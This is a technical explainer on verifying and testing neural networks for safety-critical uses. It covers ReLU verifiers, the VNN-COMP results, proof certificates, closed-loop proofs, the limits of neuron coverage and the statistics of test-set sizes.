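Suppose the limit is 20 mg per litre, the current concentration is 14, and every 100 mg of the drug raises it by at most 1.5. The concentration can rise by 6 before it reaches the limit, so the network may give at most 400 mg. The property doesn't involve time or the number of doses. It is also linear in the dose, so existing tools for neural networks can check it.

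Sirman and colleagues proved the derivation in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proof treats the network as an unknown function that has the property, much as a proof about one function in a program relies on another function's contract. It holds for any number of doses and any network with the property. A separate solver must show that a particular network has the property.

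The study leaves a good deal open:

- **The link between the proofs:** Rocq accepts the solver's answer as an axiom, without checking it. An error in the solver could invalidate the conclusion. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they report no detailed solver results.
- **The network:** they trained it on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats anybody. It was meant only to show that a network can have the property.
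- **The model of the body:** it treats the body as a single volume and assumes that the patient swallows the drug. Doctors give vancomycin for bloodstream infections through a drip, because the gut absorbs very little of it.
- **Drug already in the blood:** the printed theorem adds up only the doses that the network gives. The same reasoning should cover drug from earlier treatment if its concentration is already falling, but the theorem doesn't include it.
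- **Too little drug:** a network that gave almost nothing would satisfy the property while the infection went untreated.

The "otherwise" clause closes the corresponding gap in the furnace trip's contract, but a dosing network would need a second requirement that treatment be effective, and this is much harder to write than an upper limit. The derivation still reduces a claim about unlimited treatment to one inequality about a single dose, because the hazard is measurable and the model predicts how each dose changes it.

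### Splitting off perception

One way to address the specification problem is to divide the task so that a neural network does only the part that nobody can specify. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses an automatic braking system as its example. A neural network detects pedestrians, and a conventional program decides when to brake. Engineers can write a contract for the braking program and prove that the program meets it.

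They can then work backwards to a requirement for the network, as a deductive tool works backwards through a program. Rueß and Burton propose calculating what the controller must receive for the whole system to stay safe, and using this as the network's postcondition. If the car needs 25 metres to stop and the pedestrians are standing still, the network must report every pedestrian in the car's path by the time the car is 25 metres away. This requirement is much better than "detect pedestrians" because it shows which errors matter. For example, missing somebody at 80 metres does no harm if the network detects them by 30 metres.

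But the requirement still contains the word "pedestrian". Rueß and Burton note in a footnote that their precondition describes the environment, while the postcondition describes the system's internal picture of it. To prove that the network connects the two correctly, engineers would also need a mathematical model of how a street scene becomes an image. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that realistic sensors are hard to model, especially when weather or other conditions interfere with them.

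Researchers can avoid modelling the camera by using a perception contract. As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains, the contract specifies which outputs the network might give in each true situation. For a lane-keeping car, it might specify that the estimated position is always within 20 cm of the true one. Engineers can then prove that the car stays in its lane whenever the contract holds. The contract has to cover the network's real behaviour in at least part of the environment, such as clear daylight, and the proof applies only there.

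Aviation engineers have little guidance on deriving such figures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) reports that the aviation guidelines it examined give no examples of turning a system's safety objectives into performance requirements for a component, and don't apply to learned components.

After the split, the proof of the braking system depends on the assumption that the network reports pedestrians in time. The furnace trip similarly depends on its sensors, but engineers can heat a temperature sensor through its whole range and compare its readings with those of a reference thermometer. They can check the pedestrian detector only against a person's judgment of the images, and images have no comparable range to test.

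## Proving properties of a neural network

Engineers can try to prove requirements that are formulas over a network's inputs and outputs, such as the dosing limit for vancomycin. They use a tool called a verifier, which takes a network, a region of inputs and a property that the output should have. The verifier tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output with that property, or to find an input that doesn't.

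Once training has fixed the weights, only the ReLUs are hard to reason about, and two of them are enough to show why.

### A network with two neurons

Take the network

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between −1 and 1, and suppose that the requirement is y ≤ 2.5.

The method that takes the least computation is interval analysis, which found the overflow in the furnace filter. Each sum lies between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the requirement. The two sums cannot both be 2, because the first reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1 and the second only if x₂ is −1, but interval analysis does not track that both depend on the same x₂. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this weakness with the same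 two sums without the ReLUs. The sums add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2, but interval analysis gives an upper bound of 4.

Linear relaxation does keep track of shared inputs. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it. If z is between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here l is −2 and u is 2, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

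y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3. The bound is still above 2.5 because the line fits badly near zero, where the ReLU gives 0 and the line gives 1.

To do better, the verifier has to consider separately whether each sum is negative. Within each case a ReLU is either zero or equal to its sum, so nothing needs approximating:

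| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y equals | y is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| not negative | not negative | 2x₁ | 2 |
| not negative | negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| negative | not negative | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The true bound is 2, so the requirement holds. With only the bound of 3, a verifier would have to return "unknown", because it could not rule out an input that gives 2.8.

Each additional neuron can double the number of cases, but a neuron needs no split if its sum has the same sign throughout the region. If x₁ were between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, neither sum could be negative and y would be 2x₁. Small regions are therefore usually much easier to verify than large ones.

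### Splitting only where necessary

Verifiers avoid many of the cases by a method called branch and bound. They compute a cheap bound first and split only if it fails to settle the question. For y ≤ 2.5, this works as follows:

1. Relaxing both ReLUs gives a bound of 3, which isn't enough, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂.
2. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first ReLU is zero. Relaxing the second gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. This branch is finished without a second split.
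3. If x₁ + x₂ is not negative, relaxing the second ReLU gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier splits again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂.
4. In both of the resulting cases y is at most 2.

The proof has three final cases, while the full table has four. In a network with hundreds of neurons, finishing one branch early can remove an enormous number of cases, but branches are not guaranteed to finish early.

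A verifier can also split the input region into pieces. If it splits the example at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5, relaxation alone gives bounds of about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4 for the three pieces, which proves the requirement. But splitting the inputs could never prove the exact bound y ≤ 2, because x₁ − x₂ can be positive or negative in any rectangle that contains the corner (1, 1). The method suits networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, which have five. An image has thousands of inputs, and splitting each even once would produce far too many pieces.

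### From Reluplex to bound propagation

Reluplex, the tool Katz and colleagues used in 2017 to prove the ACAS Xu properties, instead extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It searches for a counterexample and lets its tentative solution temporarily break the ReLU rule, for example by giving a neuron an input of −1 and an output of 0.5. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

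The ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition still uses the same ten properties and now allows 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property.

Today's leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear relaxation. Its basic procedure, CROWN, extends the relaxation to many layers. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line, until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the network's inputs.

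The α is the slope of the line used to bound a ReLU from below. For any α from 0 to 1, the line αz never lies above the ReLU, so it can be used to find a lower bound on y. In the example, choosing α = 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x₁, which guarantees only that y is at least −2. Choosing α = 0 for both gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. The tool adjusts a separate α for each neuron, using the same kind of gradual improvement that trains a network.

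The tool uses β to include a split's condition in the bounds. In the branch where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, for example, it can add β(x₁ + x₂) to an upper bound for any β ≥ 0, and the bound remains valid there. If β is positive, the added term is negative for inputs outside the branch, so those inputs are less likely to raise the maximum.

All of this consists of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can calculate bounds for thousands of cases at once. The limit is memory. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 GB. Splitting the calculation between two GPUs nearly halved peak memory, but their method has to fall back on intervals in some layers, which moved the bounds on a six-layer network by up to 792 and made them useless. Splitting only the storage of the weights left every bound unchanged and reduced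 peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks.

### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking whether a given input violates a property is easy, but a method that always decided quickly whether such an input exists would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof starts from one of those problems, 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has up to three parts joined by "or", such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) gives 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such neuron per clause and adds their outputs, so the sum is 0 exactly when every clause holds. Two more neurons per variable can rule out inputs between 0 and 1, since ReLU(p)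 − ReLU(2p − 1) is positive between 0 and 1 and zero at both. Proving that the network's output never reaches 0 then amounts to proving that no choice of values satisfies the whole list.

Verification remains hard even when the network is narrow. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a 3-SAT assignment in a single input number, with one base-4 digit per variable, and shows that verification over such numbers is still NP-complete.

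NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may be easy to verify. It also doesn't establish how slow the worst case must be. Until October 2026, many computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for such a lower bound. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. If it is true, worst-case verification time would also grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

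OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with algorithms whose exponent grows in proportion to n log log n / √(log n), slightly more slowly than n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes little. Under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, from 1990, the exponent can't fall to n^0.99, or to n raised to any other fixed power below 1, and the new algorithms are consistent with this. The paper proves that such a limit carries over to any problem that can encode 3-SAT without much growth in size. The encoding above qualifies because it needs only one neuron per clause and two per variable. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no verifier can guarantee an answer for N neurons within 2^(N^0.99) steps. NP-completeness doesn't depend on either hypothesis.

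The refutation has not made verifiers faster, and the new algorithms are no use for networks of any real size. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the input size at which Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than the best existing ones. Even after Majdoddin's improvements, and with only as many clauses as variables, that size is about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, while the observable universe has around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables. Better constants would not make the approach practical, because under Majdoddin's cost model no algorithm of the same general design can be faster than existing ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

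### What verifiers can do in 2026

The best evidence on practical performance comes from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. Each test consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, none for no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. They group related tests into benchmarks and give each benchmark the same weight in the final score.

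The 2026 competition had 3,618 instances on 553 networks. The smallest networks had a few hundred parameters or fewer. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, had 138 million, compared with 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. The properties to be proved for VGGNet16 cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

α,β-CROWN won. In the regular track, which has 3,373 of the instances, it proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, or 94% in total. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 correct answers, although two researchers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without any splitting, solved 1,551. The winner's more elaborate methods therefore roughly doubled the number of solved instances.

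Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the previous year's event:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 8, of which one withdrew | 11, with 13 tools |
| Regular benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Extended benchmarks | 9 | 6 |
| First place | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN |
| Second place | NeuralSAT | Vibecheck |
| Third place | PyRAT | PyRAT |

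α,β-CROWN has now won six times in a row. The scores don't show how much it improved between the two years, because they are relative to the best result on each year's benchmarks.

The 94% is also a poor guide to an engineer's chances with a new network, because researchers choose the benchmark networks and time limits, and the competing teams vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track. A study behind one of the 2026 benchmarks ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. About 5% of the runs ended without an answer, and for one classifier 14% did.

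Those classifiers had been specially trained to be easier to verify, and they still weren't very accurate. One classified 84% of the test images correctly, but the verifier could prove that the answer was both correct and robust for only 66% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

### When a verifier is wrong

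Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, and a late bug that spoiled Agate's counterexamples added to its total.

A false proof is more dangerous than a bad counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet the competition credited the tool with 204 proofs.

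A stricter check needs instances whose answers are known in advance. One VNN-COMP benchmark turns 100 logic problems with known answers into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof, and another contains counterexamples that its designers made hard for the usual search methods to find. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build networks that are robust by design. In one construction, the first layers map the whole input region to a single point, so the network's answer can't change within the region, however complicated the later layers are. A verifier that doesn't detect this has to analyse those later layers. Their tests exposed an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

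Most proofs are about exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors may add them in a different order, so the network in the proof and the network on the aircraft can give slightly different outputs. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 demonstration by Jia and Rinard that an attacker can exploit rounding errors to break a supposedly proven robustness claim.

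The competition changed its rules for this reason. It used to accept counterexamples whose inputs were outside the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove y ≤ 2 in the two-neuron example while another "refuted" it with an input slightly above 1, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its answer didn't count against another tool's proof.

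Besides rounding, flaws in a certification method or its implementation can cause false guarantees. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews a family of methods that limit how fast a network's output can change and use that limit to calculate how far an input can safely move. Tobler and colleagues used the Dafny verifier to check one program of this kind and found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified a digit classifier as robust on 98.42% of test images, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within the certified distance. The review also describes a design weakness in several of these methods, which estimate the maximum rate of change by a calculation that approaches the true value from below. If the calculation stops early, the estimate is too low and the certified distance is too large.

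PyRAT is a verifier that can account for rounding. Its developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, but it needs a GPU to handle large networks quickly.

### Proofs that another program can check

Engineers don't have to trust a large verifier if it provides a proof that a small program can check. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions. Each certificate lists the inequalities to combine and the weight for each, so the checker only has to multiply and add.

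The three final cases of the two-neuron proof need very short certificates:

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, then y ≤ x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 1. Taking half of "x₁ ≤ 1" and half of "−x₂ ≤ 1" gives y ≤ 2.
- If neither sum is negative, then y = 2x₁. Taking twice "x₁ ≤ 1" gives y ≤ 2.
- If only x₁ − x₂ is negative, then y = x₁ + x₂. Adding "x₁ ≤ 1" and "x₂ ≤ 1" gives y ≤ 2.

The checker also has to confirm that the three cases cover every input and that the line it uses in the first case lies above the ReLU. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose where to split. For a network with d inputs, each case needs at most d + 1 inequalities, but a hard property may need millions of cases. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. Until then, accepting most of the 1,982 "proved" results means trusting the winning program.

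A checked certificate can still be about the wrong network. Developers usually write a network in PyTorch, a programming library, and export a copy in a standard file format for the verifier. George and colleagues point out that the copy may differ from the original, for example in how it treats the edges of an image, in which case the proof covers only the copy. Their system, TorchLean, defines the network once in Lean and uses that definition both to run the network and to check certificates about it. Outside tools may search for the certificates, but Lean checks each one before accepting it. TorchLean can also describe 32-bit arithmetic with its rounding, so a theorem can refer to the numbers the computer calculates. The fast GPU routines remain outside the proofs, and users have to trust them, as users of seL4 have to trust their hardware.

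### What a proof covers

If the verifier is sound and the deployed network is the one that was verified, the property is guaranteed to hold throughout the stated region. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on which region it covers.

A typical robustness proof covers one image and small changes to it. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, each colour value may change by one step out of 255, which a person would not notice. The proof does not cover a second photograph of the same object taken a moment later, because almost every pixel will have changed by more than that. Another benchmark, for indoor robots, instead covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Proving robustness for a thousand images verifies only a tiny region around each one and leaves the inputs between those regions unverified.

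A safety certificate is a function, often itself a small network, that marks some of a system's states as safe. Engineers have to prove that no marked state breaks the safety rule, and that the controller takes the system from every marked state to another marked state. If the system starts in a marked state, every state it reaches will then obey the safety rule, however long it runs. The vancomycin argument has the same form, with every concentration up to the limit as a marked state.

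VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark includes such certificates. Its networks combine the certificate, the controller and a model of the controlled system so that ordinary verifiers can process them. They have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, while some robustness benchmarks use networks with millions of parameters. The cersyve networks are small because many more neurons can change sign over a whole state space than around a single image.

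### The network in its control loop

Most of these proofs concern a network by itself. The near-collisions in complete ACAS Xu encounters show why that may not be enough. A closed-loop proof includes the system that the network controls. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe each time step by

next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

where x is the current state, F(x) is how the system changes by itself, u(x) is the network's command, B is the effect of that command, ε is a disturbance and δ is the length of the step. A verifier starts with all possible initial states, calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for each step. The system is safe if none of the sets contains a dangerous state and, where there is a goal, every path reaches it.

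The errors accumulate. Suppose the verifier stores each set as an upright rectangle, and the system rotates the set by 45 degrees at every step. The smallest upright square that contains a rotated square is √2 times as wide. After ten steps, the stored set is 32 times too wide, although the real set hasn't grown. The stored set may then overlap with dangerous states that the system can never reach.

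Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, reduces this loss by treating all the time steps as one large network and applying branch and bound to the whole. They tested it on 12 control problems from a 2025 competition. The requirement was true in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six. It took half a second for a cruise control system over 50 steps and more than 14 minutes for one navigation task. None of the six tools in the comparison could prove it in the other two, a quadrotor drone and a spacecraft docking in two dimensions. The proofs apply to a model that moves in discrete steps, so they don't cover what happens between steps or after the last one.

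Some methods avoid the time limit as the vancomycin proof does, by using a condition that the network must meet at every step. In VerSAILLE, a method described by Sirman and colleagues, the condition is a set of limits on the network's commands. Researchers have demonstrated the method on airborne collision avoidance.

If the network takes camera images as input, the loop also has to include a model of those images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses learned image generators as this model for an automatic braking system. It divides the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second, and tries to prove for each cell that the car stops before the distance reaches zero. The paper does not claim that its proofs are sound against rounding errors in the bounds. The proofs also cover only images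 that the generator can produce, so they apply to a real car only to the extent that those images match the ones from its camera.

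## Testing a neural network

Engineers can't prove that a neural network reports every pedestrian, because nobody can write that requirement as a formula over pixels. They have to test the network instead, as they do for properties that a verifier would take too long to check. Measuring structural coverage, which shows which parts of ordinary code the tests have missed, is almost useless for a neural network.

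### Why code coverage is uninformative

A program for the ACAS Xu network can compute the ReLU in one line, which a loop applies to all 300 neurons. Any input executes every line. If one neuron's sum is positive and another's is negative, the same input also exercises both outcomes of the ReLU. A single test can therefore cover all the code while revealing almost nothing about the weights, where the network's errors come from.

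Engineers could instead treat each neuron as a separate decision. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) argues that MC/DC, the coverage measure for Level A aircraft software, is then either trivial or intractable. If the neurons use a smooth function such as the arctangent, the code has no branches and one test is enough. If they use ReLUs, each neuron can be on (passing on its sum) or off, and covering every on/off pattern of the 300 neurons could take up to 2³⁰⁰ tests. Strictly, though, tests satisfy MC/DC if each neuron is on at least once and off at least once, which takes very few inputs. A useful measure has to be harder to satisfy than that but still achievable.

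### Coverage measures for neurons

The simplest substitute is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Researchers introduced it in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore. In the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the input (1, 0) makes both neurons output 1. With a threshold of zero, this one test gives 100% neuron coverage, although it covers only one of the four on/off patterns. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage in larger networks, and reports that faulty behaviour can remain even at full coverage.

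Later measures are finer. One divides each neuron's output range into, say, 100 sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts the neurons whose output leaves the expected range. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen variants.

Sun, Huang and colleagues follow MC/DC more closely in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. Their basic measure concerns pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two tests cover a pair if the earlier neuron switches between on and off, every other neuron in its layer keeps its setting, and the later neuron also switches. The six layers of the ACAS Xu network have 12,500 such pairs. Covering them all is demanding, but they are far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns.

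An example from the paper shows where the analogy with MC/DC fails. Neurons A, B and C feed neuron D with weights 2, −7 and 1. In the first test, A outputs 0.4 and the others 0, so D's sum is 0.8. In the second, B outputs 2 and the others 0, so D's sum is −14. A and D both switch off between the tests. B counts as on in both, because the paper treats a sum of exactly zero as on, and C is off in both. The two tests therefore cover the pair A and D, but B switched D off, since without B, D's sum would have fallen only to 0, which still counts as on. A neuron that stays on can still change its output by any amount, unlike a condition in a program, which can't change a decision while it stays true. Sun and colleagues add three measures that account for such changes, but testers then have to decide how large a change must be to count.

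### Whether coverage tracks errors

Researchers have mostly judged these measures by whether tests with higher coverage reveal more errors. The errors are usually adversarial examples, inputs changed so slightly that a person would still give the same answer, but the network gives a different one. Early studies found that adding adversarial examples to a test set raised its coverage, which seemed encouraging.

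In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) described a preliminary study in which they found adversarial examples throughout the space, in every kind of region defined by the coverage measures. They concluded that earlier tools had probably found errors mainly because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they achieved high coverage.

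Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) later ran a much larger experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard methods of generating adversarial examples so that the examples would also activate more neurons. They produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images for eight networks, which recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. Of 64 results on the link between neuron coverage and the number of errors found, only two showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to have less natural images. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

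Coverage has also been a poor guide to retraining. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) examined networks retrained on tests from a coverage-guided search. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage went up, but the networks' quality did not rise with it.

The most recent results, from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), concern language models. The researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two sets of variants with similar small typing errors, one that left the model's answers unchanged and one that made them wrong. If coverage reflected errors, the second set should have raised it much more. Across seven measures, the variants that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless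 ones, so almost all the gain came from adding new texts of any kind. For one family of models, the share of neurons leaving their expected range rose by 19.3 percentage points with the harmless variants and 19.8 with the others.

Ren and colleagues did find that coverage reflects how varied a test set is. In 44 of 56 comparisons, coverage ranked three test sets in the expected order, from 5,000 different texts down to many slight variations on a few. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) had already questioned this kind of comparison in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, because inputs that look nearly identical to a person may be very different to the network.

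Kim and colleagues mainly criticize a newer measure called NLC, which for a single neuron is the variance of its output. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a coverage of 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set. NLC's developers suggest ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

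Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the errors it reveals, because a set of very difficult inputs may expose many errors while covering little of the network's behaviour. The objection is fair, since coverage of ordinary code also helps engineers find missing requirements and unwanted code. But a neuron that never turns on reveals neither, because no requirement specifies what it is for. Testers can reasonably use neuron coverage to compare the variety of two test sets, but not to claim that they have tested enough.

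### What a passed test shows

One test of simple code can cover many inputs. If the code only compares a reading with a limit of 2,800, and a reading of 2,801 trips the furnace, then all 1,295 possible readings above the limit will trip it. A neural network has no written comparison that shows which inputs it will treat alike, and it may give different answers for two nearby inputs.

A failed test is also less useful for a neural network than for simple software. An engineer can trace a wrong furnace output to two lines in the wrong order and swap them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) observes that nobody can find the place in the code where a network mistook a cat for a dog. Developers usually retrain the network with more examples instead. The new version can fail tests that the old one passed, so the team has to rerun all the tests and proofs.

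Wiesbrock concludes that only a statistical evaluation of many tests is informative. Engineers then treat the tests as a sample and estimate from it how often the network will be wrong in use.

### How many images a claim needs

Suppose a pedestrian detector must have an error rate below one in 10,000 images. By the formula for failure-free tests, engineers can show this with 95% confidence if the detector makes no errors on about 30,000 independent images. If they want to allow some errors, they need more images, and they must decide before the test starts how many errors to allow.

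| Errors allowed | Images needed | Chance that a network with half the permitted error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% |

The smallest test is therefore a poor choice unless the network is much better than required. A detector that is wrong on one image in 20,000, half the allowed error rate, would still fail that test more than three times in four.

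A detector that passes a test for an error rate of 10⁻⁴ per image can still average 3.6 errors per hour at ten images per second. Many would be harmless, because the detector would find the pedestrian in the next image a tenth of a second later. Others would persist over many images in a row, and the error rate per image doesn't show how often this happens.

A second detector doesn't remove the need for data, because engineers would have to show that the two detectors fail independently, as with redundant programs. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) derives how much data this takes. If each detector misses one pedestrian in 100, for a combined miss rate of 10⁻⁴, the paper's formula gives about 38,000 images at 95% confidence even when the observed correlation is zero, compared with 30,000 for testing the pair directly.

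### Related images and reused tests

The engineers can claim an error rate below 0.01% only if the 30,000 images are independent. If the images come from 300 drives, with 100 from each, and all the images from a given drive are equally easy or equally hard, the test contains only 300 independent observations, and the engineers can only claim a rate below 1%. Errors on the same drive are usually only partly correlated. Under a standard correction from survey statistics, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 30,000 images to the equivalent of about 2,750 independent ones, which supports a rate of roughly 0.11%. Even a correlation of 0.01 roughly halves the effective number of images.

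Errors can cluster because they share a cause. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. They used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how doubts about the independence of test outcomes affect a safety claim. In some cases, a test with no failures gave less confidence than a test with a few, because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, while a run of successes leaves that doubt open.

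Reusing the test images weakens the claim in another way. Suppose developers train 20 versions of the detector, test each on 30,000 images and keep one that makes no errors. If every version has a true error rate of 10⁻⁴, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developers could then report 95% confidence in a network that doesn't meet the requirement.

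Repeated testing becomes less reliable if developers adjust the training to fix the errors they find, because the network then gradually learns the test. Each version therefore needs new images. The pass mark also has to be stricter, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. With 20 attempts, about 60,000 images per version would keep the total chance of a lucky pass below 5%.

### Rare cases and changed conditions

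A measured error rate also depends on the mix of test images. In Wiesbrock's example, a network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the separate results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

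The right weights are much harder to find for a street or a railway line. Wiesbrock proposes a model of the operational domain, using automatic trains as the example. Engineers list the features that matter, such as weather, track, signals and people. They estimate how common each one is and describe how some depend on others, such as temperature on the season. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, and testers draw their test cases from the result. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses such frequencies to combine evidence about robustness from different parts of the input space into one estimate of how often the network is wrong. Both methods depend on accurate frequencies.

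An overall error rate can also hide a complete failure on a rare case. If one image in 20,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, a detector that misses every one of them could still meet the limit of one error in 10,000. A test with 30,000 images would contain 1.5 such images on average and would have a 22% chance of containing none. The National Academies report explains that training can encourage this kind of failure because learning algorithms tend to trade accuracy on rare cases for better results on common ones.

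Distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the data that a network meets in use. The report describes three causes:

- **Gaps in the data:** a network that has learned stop signs from clear photographs may not recognise them in a snowstorm.
- **Simulation:** developers often simulate dangerous situations because they can't collect enough real ones, and the simulated images differ from real ones.
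- **A different mix:** a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital that treats military veterans, because cases that used to be rare are now common.

If only the mix of cases has changed, engineers who know the error rate for each kind of case can reweight those rates to get the new overall error rate, as with the cats and dogs. They can't do this for kinds of cases missing from the test data, because there are no results to reweight.

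### Shortcuts and adversarial search

Some errors stay hidden however many test images come from the same collection as the training data. For example, a network that recognises bears by the snow around them will do well on those images. Testers can expose this shortcut by changing the backgrounds, and nobody needs to label the new images because the right answers stay the same. The National Academies report also recommends tools that show which parts of an image influenced the network's answer.

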